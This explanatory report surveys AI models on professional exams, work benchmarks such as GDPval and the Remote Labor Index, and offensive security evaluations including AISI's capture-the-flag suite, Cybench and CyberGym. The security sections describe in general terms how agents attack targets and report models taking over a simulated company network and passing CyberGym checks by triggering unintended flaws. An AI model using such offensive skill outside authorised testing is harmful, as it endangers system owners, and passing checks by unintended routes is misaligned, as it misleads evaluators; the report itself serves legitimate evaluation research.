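The Korean tests show a similar pattern. Many models passed the medical licences in 2025, but models with fewer than 20 billion parameters passed no licences in any other field. It probably helps that medical knowledge is much the same everywhere, because a model can use what it learned from English textbooks. The pharmacist's exam is a partial exception because one of its subjects covers Korean law. Three models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, scored over 85% on the exam but failed because they fell below the minimum in that subject.

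### Finance and accounting

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Pass Accounting Certification Exams?* (2023), Eulerich, Sanatizadeh and colleagues tested ChatGPT on four accounting certification exams, including the certified public accountant (CPA) exam. The GPT-3.5 version averaged 53.1% and failed. GPT-4 scored about 16 points higher. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the average by about 7 more points, and giving the model tools such as a calculator raised it by another 9, to 85.1%, and it passed all four exams. Roughly half the total gain came from the examples and tools rather than the better model.

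A similar change came a little later on the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams, which investment professionals take in three levels. Callanan, Mbakwe and colleagues concluded in *Can GPT Models Be Financial Analysts?* (2023) that ChatGPT would probably fail the first two levels, but that GPT-4 had a decent chance of passing them if the prompt included examples or encouraged it to reason in steps.

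In December 2025, Patel, Chen and colleagues reported in *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* that six models passed all three levels on a set of 980 mock exam questions. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.6% on Level I, and GPT-5 scored 94.3% on Level II. Level III includes written answers, on which Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 92.0%. The CFA Institute does not publish its pass marks, so the researchers relied on estimates from earlier studies, but scores this high leave little doubt about the first two levels. The written result deserves more caution because the institute's examiners did not mark the answers.

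Earlier in the same year, by contrast, none of the models that Hong and colleagues tested, including o1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed the Korean accountancy exam. One reason may be that the models in the CFA study were mostly newer. Hong and colleagues also found that turning on a model's reasoning mode raised many accountancy scores, which makes sense because that exam involves so much calculation. It made little difference on the exam for judicial scriveners, who prepare legal documents, perhaps because more reasoning can't supply a rule of Korean law that the model doesn't know. No model passed that exam either.

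### Other exams of 2025 and 2026

Large general-purpose models do very well on some exams and fail others that look similar. Witherspoon and colleagues at the company Superset Labs gave ten models a sample of the exam for the US privacy certificate. GPT-5 got 93.4% of the 90 questions right, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 91.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 90.0%. The association that runs the exam keeps its scoring formula secret, but outside estimates suggest that the pass mark is between 66% and 83%. All three models scored lowest, or close to it, on state privacy laws.

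European patent law was harder. Candidates have to pass a qualifying exam before they can represent clients at the European Patent Office, and until recently it began with a pre-examination. In *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations* (2025), Khera, Alamian and colleagues tested models on the legal questions from 12 pre-examination papers. Each question has four true-or-false statements, so guessing gives about 50%. OpenAI's o1 did best with 82%, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 75% and GPT-4o with 70%.

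Khera and colleagues conclude that no model could have passed the whole examination, because none averaged 90%, the level they take as the professional standard. That conclusion depends heavily on their threshold. They left the second half of the exam paper, on patent claims, out of the main comparison because some models could not handle so many diagrams.

The Japanese bar exam shows how much the format can matter. Its multiple-choice questions often ask candidates to judge several statements together, and mistakes are penalized heavily. On a four-point question with five linked answers, one mistake leaves two points and two mistakes leave none. In *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026), Shin gave GPT-4.1 the 2024 exam. It scored an average of 67.0 out of 175, well below the pass mark of 93. In constitutional law, it scored 8 out of 50, below the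 20 that candidates need.

Shin told GPT-4.1 to give only the answer, so it had to judge all the statements without writing out its reasoning. Written reasoning tends to help on this kind of task. With a different prompt, the same model could probably have scored well above 67, and reasoning models might do better still.

All the models in the Korean, patent and Japanese tests date from 2025 or earlier. The models that took over AISI's simulated company network in December 2026 are much newer, so the older models' failures are weak evidence about how the newer ones would do on the same exams.

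### Small and specially trained models

Small models do much worse on the same questions. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters got 63.3% on the privacy sample, 30 points below GPT-5. On the patent questions, a later version of the same size did no better than guessing. Special training can close some of the gap and can also help a larger model with an unfamiliar format.

Shin fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Japanese bar papers from 2019 to 2023 and had it check each answer once before submitting. Its average score rose from 67.0 to 94.7, less than two points above the pass mark. Another copy, trained on a much larger set of Japanese bar questions that other researchers had split into separate true-or-false statements, scored only 64.0 without the checking step. The model apparently needed practice at combining points of law as well as knowledge of each one. The passing result covers one year's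 multiple-choice paper.

Nuclear plants often can't send technical documents to an outside company, so Hwang and colleagues wanted a model small enough to run on one workstation without a network connection. They picked Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google with 31 billion parameters, and tested it on the basic engineering exam that US reactor operators used to take. The exam has about 50 questions, and candidates need 80% to pass, with no rounding up.

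Without fine-tuning or search, Gemma 4 got 51.9% of the questions right and failed all 14 exam papers from 2015 to 2021. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 3,577 questions from the official question banks, with explanations written by a stronger model, and let it search government handbooks. With both changes, it passed 8 of the 14.

The model averaged 79.8% over all the questions, just below the pass mark, so it would fail if the 14 papers were one long exam. With an average this close to the pass mark, whether it passes depends on which paper it gets. The researchers removed every training question that matched a test question word for word, but some test questions were altered versions of those in the question banks, so the model may have had a slight advantage. Human operators also had to pass a practical test and a second written exam, which covered their own plant.

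### Written papers

A written exam requires candidates to find the issues, choose the relevant law and build an argument, without the answer options that a multiple-choice test provides. In 2025 a Polish team (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*) gave AI models both kinds of test from the exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over government contracts. The official examining committee marked the models' written work by the same standards as human candidates' papers. The team did not see the questions in advance and kept to the official time limits. Human candidates must already be qualified lawyers with at least five years' experience, so this is a harder test than a bar exam.

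On the 50 knowledge questions, GPT-4.1 scored 72% without help and 84% with a simple search of Polish statutes. A more elaborate search system had done best on past papers, with 88.4%, but scored only 74% on the real exam. With so few questions, the ten-point gap between the two search systems amounts to five answers.

In the written part of the exam, candidates write a judgment in a given case. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a smaller Polish model called Bielik all failed this part. They cited the wrong provisions, made things up and argued poorly. Some of these weaknesses may have come from the researchers' software, which broke the case into separate allegations and assembled the judgment from the results.

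The Thai test produced a less one-sided result. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues had eight models and 42 law students answer the same three essay questions. The examiners did not know that any of the answers came from models. The models averaged 13.12 out of 30, below the usual pass mark of 15 but within the range of the students' scores. The models included large commercial and open-weight models, so the average probably understates the ability of the best ones.

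### Scores, pass marks and graders

The year given is the year of the study, and some of the models are older. "Key" means researchers or a program checked the answers against an answer key.

| Exam | Model | Year | Score | Pass mark | Grader | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bar, multiple choice | GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 50.3% | None for this part alone | Key | Bommarito and Katz |
| US bar, whole exam | GPT-4 | 2023 | 297 of 400 | Usually 270 | Key; researchers for essays | Katz and colleagues |
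| US medical licensing, practice questions | Med-PaLM 2 (adapted for medicine) | 2023 | 86.5% | About 60% | Key | Google |
| Four US accounting certificates | GPT-4 with examples and tools | 2023 | 85.1% on average | Varies; passed all four | Key | Eulerich and colleagues |
| CFA Level I, mock exams | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 2025 | 97.6% | Unpublished | Key | Patel and colleagues |
| CFA Level II, mock exams | GPT-5 | 2025 | 94.3% | Unpublished | Key | Patel and colleagues |
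| 14 Korean licences | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning mode | 2025 | Passed 12 | Usually 60%, and 40% in each subject | Key | Hong and colleagues |
| US privacy certificate, sample exam | GPT-5 | 2025 | 93.4% | Unpublished; estimates of 66% to 83% | Key | Witherspoon and colleagues |
| European patent pre-exam, legal part | o1 | 2025 | 82% | 90%, chosen by the researchers | Key | Khera and colleagues |
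| Polish appeal board, written paper | GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Bielik | 2025 | All failed | Official threshold | Official committee | Karp and colleagues |
| Thai bar, three essays | Average of eight models | 2026 | 13.12 of 30 | 15 | Bar examiners | Akarajaradwong and colleagues |
| Japanese bar, multiple choice | GPT-4.1 | 2026 | 67.0 of 175 | 93 | Key | Shin |
| Japanese bar, multiple choice | GPT-4.1, specially trained | 2026 | 94.7 of 175 | 93 | Key | Shin |
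| US reactor operator fundamentals | Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 2026 | Passed 0 of 14 papers | 80% | Key | Hwang and colleagues |
| US reactor operator fundamentals | Gemma 4 31B, specially trained, with search | 2026 | Passed 8 of 14 papers | 80% | Key | Hwang and colleagues |

### Models as graders

Human examiners are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use one model to grade another's essays. In Poland, Karp and colleagues gave GPT-4o the exam committee's eight marking criteria, worth 100 points in all, and had it mark the judgments models had written. Its marks often differed from the committee's, and the researchers concluded that models can't yet replace independent examiners.

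A disagreement between a model and a human doesn't show which of them is wrong, and human examiners also disagree with each other. In the Thai study, three bar examiners and 26 models each marked the same 15 answers, using the same official rules and reference solutions. Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when all graders give the same marks, 0 when they agree no more than by chance, and negative when they agree less than that. Alpha was 0.36 among the three examiners and 0.77 among three leading models.

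The models' higher agreement may not mean they are more reliable graders, because nearly all the difference came from one question about company law. On the ten answers to the other two questions, the examiners agreed with each other as well as the three models did, with an alpha of 0.75 for both groups. On the five answers to the company law question, the examiners' alpha fell to −0.34.

The three examiners disagreed about candidates who reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decided the case. The official rules don't specify how to mark such an answer. Two examiners treated it as good reasoning and gave it 6 to 8 points out of 10, while the third considered it unusable and gave it 1 or 2. Both views are defensible because the conclusion is right but the reasoning is incomplete.

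Of the 26 models, 22 gave marks in or near the generous range, and three fell in between. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, came close to the strict examiner, and not consistently. A researcher who chose a grading model for its agreement with the average examiner would pick a generous one and might never learn that a strict reading existed.

The study had only three examiners and 15 answers, so it can't show how common such disputes are. But a single dispute can matter a lot, because a gap of at least four points on one question is large when the pass mark is 15 out of 30. One of the two generous examiners had marked that question for all 50 candidates, including the eight models. The strict examiner would probably have given some students and some models a lower total.

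Human experts can also value qualities that an answer key doesn't measure. In the patent study, professionals marked the models' explanations without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the explanations from a copy of Llama that got 50% of the answers right to those from another copy that got 55%, because they found the reasoning clearer.

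## What exam scores show about professional work

People who pass a licensing exam usually also have skills that the exam doesn't test. A new lawyer, for example, has spent years reading cases and dealing with people, and has probably learned to notice when a client leaves something out. Language models learn the exam material in a very different way, so a passing score doesn't show that they have the other skills.

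### New and altered questions

An exam score may not even measure a model's knowledge of the subject, because the questions may have been in its training data, a problem called contamination. A developer can search that data for the text of the exam, but the search can miss questions that someone has reworded or translated. Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders usually have to rely on indirect checks. They can use questions written after the model's training ended, or change old questions so that the memorised answer becomes wrong.

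Models score well even on recent exam papers. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four models scored between 95.6% (Grok-4) and 97.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) on the 2019 and 2025 papers of Japan's national medical exam, 793 questions in all. The 2025 paper came out in the same year as the models, so it had much less time to get into their training data. Even if all of Grok-4's mistakes, about 35, were on the 2025 paper, it would still have got about 91% of that paper right.

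Altering the questions lowers scores more. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, the benchmark based on the US medical licensing exam, and replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked whether the new option was correct, and 68 questions passed. Six models answered both versions of these questions, with a prompt that encouraged step-by-step reasoning.

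| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that really reasons should do equally well on both versions, since the medicine hasn't changed. This seems too strict, because to choose "None of the other answers", a candidate has to rule out every other option instead of recognising a good one. Medical questions often ask for the best next step, and the second-best step can look reasonable once the best is removed. Doctors would probably lose some marks too, but the study had no human group to show how many.

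Contamination can't fully explain the drops either. MedQA has been public since 2020, so all six models may have trained on it, yet the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost far less than the others. Some of the drop probably comes from a tendency to pick the most familiar-looking option, which reasoning training seems to weaken. The sizes of the drops are uncertain because the test had only 68 questions, and DeepSeek-R1's true drop could be anywhere from about 3 to 19 points. The tests also date from March and April 2025, so they don't cover any 2026 models.

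A newer test, *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, takes only MedQA questions that a model has already answered correctly and changes them. One change adds sentences that make a wrong option seem common. Starting from correct answers helps separate missing knowledge from fragile knowledge. It may also slightly overstate how much the changes lower accuracy, because a model that first guessed correctly could get the same question wrong on a second try.

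### People working with a model

A patient's first message to a chatbot often omits relevant facts that an exam question would include. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study led by the University of Oxford, tested what happens when ordinary people ask LLMs for medical help. The researchers asked each of 1,298 UK adults to imagine facing one or two of ten medical scenarios at home. Participants chose what to do on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

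One group used GPT-4o, another used Llama 3, and a third used Cohere's Command R+. A control group used any source they liked. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group. Physicians had decided in advance which course of action was right for each scenario, and other physicians had listed the relevant conditions.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Most of the models' advantage in identifying conditions was lost in conversation with users, who named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. These users did no better than the control group on either measure.

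All three models date from 2024. No one seems to have repeated the study with a 2026 model, which might ask better follow-up questions. A higher exam score wouldn't show whether a newer model works better with users, since the 2024 models already did very well alone.

Trained users have had mixed results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave half of 50 US physicians access to GPT-4 for a set of difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those with only their usual resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it missed much of the help it could have provided.

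Medical students gained far more in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 participants. Students with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. On one case, a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right and none of the others did. The students had more room to improve than experienced physicians, and unlike the public, they had learned which symptoms matter. Almost all of them had used language models before. Together, the trials suggest that the benefit depends heavily on the user and how hard the case is for them.

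Models can also be tested in the role of clinician. In *MentalHospital* (2026), 12 models, 8 human experts and 14 trainees interviewed simulated psychiatric patients. On five objective measures of clinical competence, the experts averaged 37 percentage points higher than Baichuan-M2, the best of the specialised medical models, and the trainees averaged 27 points higher. But the best models matched or beat the experts in expressed empathy and in the suitability of the treatment they proposed. The models did worst at interviewing, which a multiple-choice exam doesn't test.

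### Comparing finished work

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, tests whether models can complete work that professionals do on a computer. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) hired professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own jobs. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and accounting. One task is to prepare a price quote for medical equipment, and another is to write a report on an insurance claim.

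For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation received the request, any reference files, and the finished work of a model and a professional. They ranked the work without being told who had produced it, and each comparison took over an hour on average. The score is

(comparisons the model won + ties) ÷ all comparisons

The graders may still have guessed the source sometimes, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. They also agreed with each other only 71% of the time. When new experts looked at tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred GPT-5's version in about 23% of their ratings.

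Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score in the first GDPval results, at 47.6%. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, GPT-5.5 reached 84.9% in April 2026, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%. These seem to be the latest official figures. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra in September didn't include a GDPval score. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, ran Astra on GDPval tasks, but its version ranks models against each other rather than against professionals.

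A score of 84.9% doesn't mean that a model can replace 84.9% of a professional's work. Someone still has to check the result, and Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time this takes. If a professional tries the model once and does the job personally whenever the result isn't good enough, the expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's working time, R is the time to review the result, w is the chance that the result is good enough, and H is the time the professional would need alone. On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won outright 39% of the time, which gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a professional, but using it would make the professional only 1.12 times as fast.

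With a success rate of 84.9% and everything else unchanged, the total would fall to about 175 minutes, most of it spent on reviewing. This calculation counts every tie as good enough and ignores the consequences of serious mistakes that the reviewer misses. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing results as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

GDPval also gives models more help than most jobs do. The prompt contains everything the model needs, and the model submits its work once, without talking to anyone. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

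### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses jobs that clients had already paid for. The researchers bought most of the projects from freelancers on Upwork. Each of the 240 projects includes the client's brief, the files needed to do the work, and the freelancer's finished product. Examples include designing a ring, animating an advertisement and drawing a floor plan. The average project took the freelancer 29 hours, though half took 11.5 hours or less.

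In Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, human judges compare an AI agent's work with a freelancer's on a three-point scale. The agent's version scores 1 if a reasonable client would reject it, 2 if the client would accept it and it meets the brief as well as the freelancer's, and 3 if it is better than the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that score 2 or 3, by majority vote of three judges. *RLI* reports a 94.4% agreement rate among judges, but high agreement is to be expected when nearly every project fails.

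When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The latest results, in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, are 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some reports, including The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, gave 16.1% for Fable 5, which was calculated before the judges had scored all 240 projects.

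Some of the increase comes from better test conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that agents in the first tests had one hour per project and little of the software that the work required. In the latest tests they had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised their drafts. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had much the same set-up as Fable 5, so Fable 5's lead over them is probably due more to the model than to the test conditions.

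The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with a model. It adjusted the automated judge until the verdicts matched those of humans on older models, but the judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from the human judges. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, while the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge that can't use the 3D software well enough to open the file will miss this. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help track progress, but it overstates how much work the best models can do.

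### Why the scores differ so much

GPT-5.5 scores 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, though both compare its work with a professional's.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Experts wrote them, based on their own jobs | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Typical product | Text, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
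| What judges decide | Which work they prefer, or a tie | Whether a client would accept it as at least equal |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Latest best score | 84.9% | 15.8% |

Most of the difference probably comes from the type of work. Brand and Burnham note that models are weaker with images, sound and video than with text, and GDPval consists mostly of research and writing. Many Remote Labor Index projects also require design software, and agents have had to use free alternatives because programs such as Photoshop don't run on the testers' Linux computers. Mazeika and colleagues also left out back-end programming because judges couldn't easily evaluate it on a web page, though programming is one of the things models do best. The automation rate therefore probably underestimates what models can do across all remote work.

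Project length is a less convincing explanation. On GDPval, models win more often on short tasks. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success didn't fall on projects that took humans longer. Models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished some long ones in minutes.

The standard of judgement may also matter, since a GDPval grader might prefer a well-formatted report that a paying client would still send back. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about how OpenAI gets its graders to think like customers. Nobody has had the same judges score both sets of tasks, so the size of this effect is unknown.

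### Two readings of the gap

Exams may greatly overstate competence because they leave out clients, context and responsibility. GPT-4o answered 85% of the original medical questions correctly in Bedi and colleagues' study, but GDPval's experts preferred its work to a professional's only 12.5% of the time, and members of the public made no better medical decisions with its help. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also leave out much of what exams do, since neither includes a client who changes their mind or an employer who has to answer for a mistake. Irrelevant files may also make the work harder. APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal tasks, puts the useful documents among unrelated ones, and its top score in February 2026 was 30%. Its designers also chose tasks that models find difficult, so the unrelated documents only partly explain the low score.

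On the other reading, an exam that stays the same still tracks real progress, and the gap at work is closing. Models that did better on exams have mostly done better at work. The best GDPval score rose by 37 points in about seven months, and the best automation rate rose sixfold in less than a year. Progress continues on newer tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 41.4% for Astra and 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. OpenAI chose which results to publish, but scores have also risen on the Remote Labor Index, which OpenAI doesn't run.

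Both readings can be right, because an exam pass is weak evidence that a model can do a job but better evidence that it has improved on a model that failed. Exams stop measuring improvement once models score near the maximum. The Japanese medical exam, for example, has little room left for higher scores, although later models may become far more useful to doctors.

The readings lead to different predictions. If clients, context and responsibility are separate obstacles, scores on self-contained tasks should keep rising while people who rely on models gain much less. If they are harder versions of the same problem, those people should see the gains too, perhaps after a delay. Repeating the Oxford study with each new generation of models would be a fairly cheap way to test this. Another would be a version of GDPval in which the prompt omits important facts and a client supplies them only in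 response to questions from the model.

Evidence from real jobs would be better still. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published with Upwork in November 2026, reports that demand for freelance services is shifting as AI use grows, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets. Both companies have a commercial interest in the result, and clients may be unhappy with work they were willing to pay for. A more direct test would randomly assign similar jobs to professionals with and without a model, then count the hours they spent checking, the corrections clients asked for and the mistakes found months later.

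## Offensive skill on single security tasks

A program can usually check whether an attack on a computer worked, whereas professionals can disagree about whether a report or a design is good enough. Security tests therefore need fewer human judges than tests of most other professional work. Their results still depend on which tasks the testers choose, how long they let a model run and what they count as a success.

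### How a capture-the-flag test runs

In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to recover a hidden string called the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is a public benchmark of 40 such tasks from four hacking competitions, so anyone can see how such a test works.

The agent gets a short description of the goal and some files. It works inside a container, which keeps its software separate from the rest of the machine, and has standard security tools. If the task involves a server, the server runs in its own container. In one task, the target is a website protected by one-time passwords. The agent can study a copy of the site's code, but the copy contains a dummy flag, so the agent has to attack the running site to get the real one.

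An attempt ends when the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit, which was 15 rounds in the main Cybench experiment. A program then compares the answer with the flag and scores it 1 or 0.

Competitions usually sort their tasks by skill:

- Web security tasks involve flaws in websites and the services behind them.
- Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code.
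- Cryptography tasks involve mistakes in the way a system uses encryption.
- Exploitation means turning a flaw into control over a program.
- Forensics means reconstructing what happened from the traces left on a system.

AISI's own suite has 95 tasks that cover much the same skills, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute sorts them into four levels by the experience a person would need: technical non-expert, apprentice (under a year), practitioner and expert (typically more than ten years).

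Every capture-the-flag task has a solution, and the agent can rely on this. A real attacker often doesn't know whether the target has a usable flaw, and may give up too early or spend weeks on a system that has none.

### From attempts to a pass rate

A model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so testers repeat each task. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* generally uses ten attempts per task and reports the average share that succeed. Some testers instead count the tasks that a model solves at least once, which gives much higher figures. If a model has a chance p of solving a task on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is

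1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a task in 20% of independent attempts, it has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Counting a task as solved when any attempt succeeds may suit an attacker who can keep trying without being noticed, but it makes an unreliable model look reliable.

A pass rate also needs an interval, because a different set of tasks would have given a different result. The best model in the first Cybench tests solved 7 of the 40 tasks, or 17.5%. The standard error is √(0.175 × 0.825 ÷ 40), or about 6 percentage points, so a 95% interval of roughly two standard errors each way runs from 6% to 29%. The second-best model's pass rate, 12.5%, was well inside that interval.

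More attempts at the same 40 tasks would narrow this interval only a little, because they would not reduce the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* accounts for chance in both the choice of tasks and the outcomes of attempts. Its method draws tasks at random from the suite, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then draws attempts at each task in the same way and recalculates the result. It repeats this 1,000 times and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

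Confidence intervals do not account for the effect of a small token budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security testing company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. The average attempt at the higher limit cost about $10, but a full evaluation needs many attempts. Irregular suggests dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes, because the cost per success is easier to compare with what an attack might be worth to a criminal. For example, ten attempts at $10 each with two successes would cost $50 per success.

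A tight token budget affects long tasks most. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent uses thousands of tokens on tasks that take a person a minute, and millions on tasks that take an hour. If a model's score is still rising when the tokens run out, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

Scores also depend on the scaffold, meaning the tools and instructions a model is given. AISI raised one model's success rate by nearly 10 points after two weeks of improving its scaffold. Models can also fail for reasons unrelated to skill. For example, a model that refuses a task scores zero even if it could have done it. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 records of test runs and found both refusals and faulty tool use.

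### AISI's results, 2023 to 2026

AI models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in late 2023 to just over 10% in early 2024 and about 50% in 2025. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks.

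| AISI publication | Level | Model | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Apprentice | Best models of late 2023 | Under 9% |
| December 2025 | Apprentice | Best models of 2025 | About 50% |
| April 2026, on Mythos Preview | Apprentice | Mythos Preview | About 85% |
| April 2026, on Mythos Preview | Practitioner | Mythos Preview | About 93% |
| April 2026, on Mythos Preview | Expert | Mythos Preview | 73% |
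| Spring 2026, on GPT-5.5 | Expert | GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Spring 2026, on GPT-5.5 | Expert | Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| Spring 2026, on GPT-5.5 | Expert | GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Spring 2026, on GPT-5.5 | Expert | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

In the sequence 9%, 50%, 71.4%, the first two figures are for apprentice tasks and the third is for expert tasks, so they don't form a single trend. The closest continuation of the apprentice series is Mythos Preview's 85%, reported by The Decoder. That result used at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The April tests allowed 50 million for practitioner and expert tasks, so Mythos Preview's higher score on practitioner tasks doesn't mean they were easier for it.

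Even two results at the same level may not be comparable. Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert tasks in one publication and 68.6% in the next. The tasks, the set-up or the version of the model may have changed, and chance may have played a part. Comparing GPT-5.5's 71.4% with the earlier 73% would suggest that it was slightly worse than Mythos Preview, although it did slightly better in the direct comparison.

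GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview is tiny. All four percentages in the GPT-5.5 comparison are consistent with five attempts at each of 21 tasks. If that was the setup, GPT-5.5 had three more successes than Mythos Preview out of 105 attempts. Its 19-point lead over GPT-5.4 is less likely to be due to chance, though with so few tasks the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

The suite is also close to saturation, at least for long tasks. Six of its tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. Even with the 2.5-million-token limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. A newer version of Mythos Preview solved all six every time with the limit in place. The longest task takes an expert about 12 hours, so these results can't show how much longer a task either model could complete. AISI keeps the limit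 partly because, without it, the models succeed too often for the institute to calculate their time horizons.

In 2026, AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Skills that a developer restricts in its newest model may therefore be available without restrictions within a year.

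### Cybench and CyberGym

AISI keeps its tasks private, which protects them from contamination but prevents outsiders from checking them. Public benchmarks have the opposite problem.

When Cybench came out in August 2024, the best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues measured each task's difficulty by how long the first human team to solve it took in the original competition. No model solved a task that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes, and the hardest task had taken almost 25 hours. Models could often do parts of a task without finishing it. OpenAI's o1-preview completed 10% of the tasks but got 46.8% of the intermediate steps right when given them as separate questions.

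These scores are now useful mainly as a baseline. In 2024, the limit was tasks with a competition time of 11 minutes. By 2026, models reliably succeeded on tasks that AISI estimated at eight hours or more, which is a very large increase even though the two measures differ.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 1,507 known flaws from 188 open-source projects. In the main version of the test, the agent gets a description of a flaw and the program's code from before the repair. It has to produce an input, such as a malformed file, that triggers the flaw. Scoring is automatic, and an attempt succeeds if the input crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one.

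Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 17.9% of the tasks at launch. GPT-5 scored 7.7% without extended reasoning and 22.0% with it. By November 2026, *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) reported 85.3% for GLM-5.3, a successor to the GLM-5.2 that AISI had tested. Other models may have scored higher, and the set-ups differed, but better software around the model is unlikely on its own to explain a rise of more than 60 points.

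Ding and Wu wanted to know whether the successful inputs had triggered the right flaw. The repaired version of a program may contain several repairs, so an input can pass by triggering a different flaw that the developers also fixed. In one task, the intended flaw was in the code that reads one kind of table in a font file, but GLM-5.3 passed by finding a missing check in the code for another part of the file.

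Of GLM-5.3's 1,286 passes, 89 triggered the wrong flaw and another 10 lacked enough evidence to tell. Without these 99, its score falls to 78.8%. The researchers relied on a language model for many of these judgements, so the exact number is uncertain.

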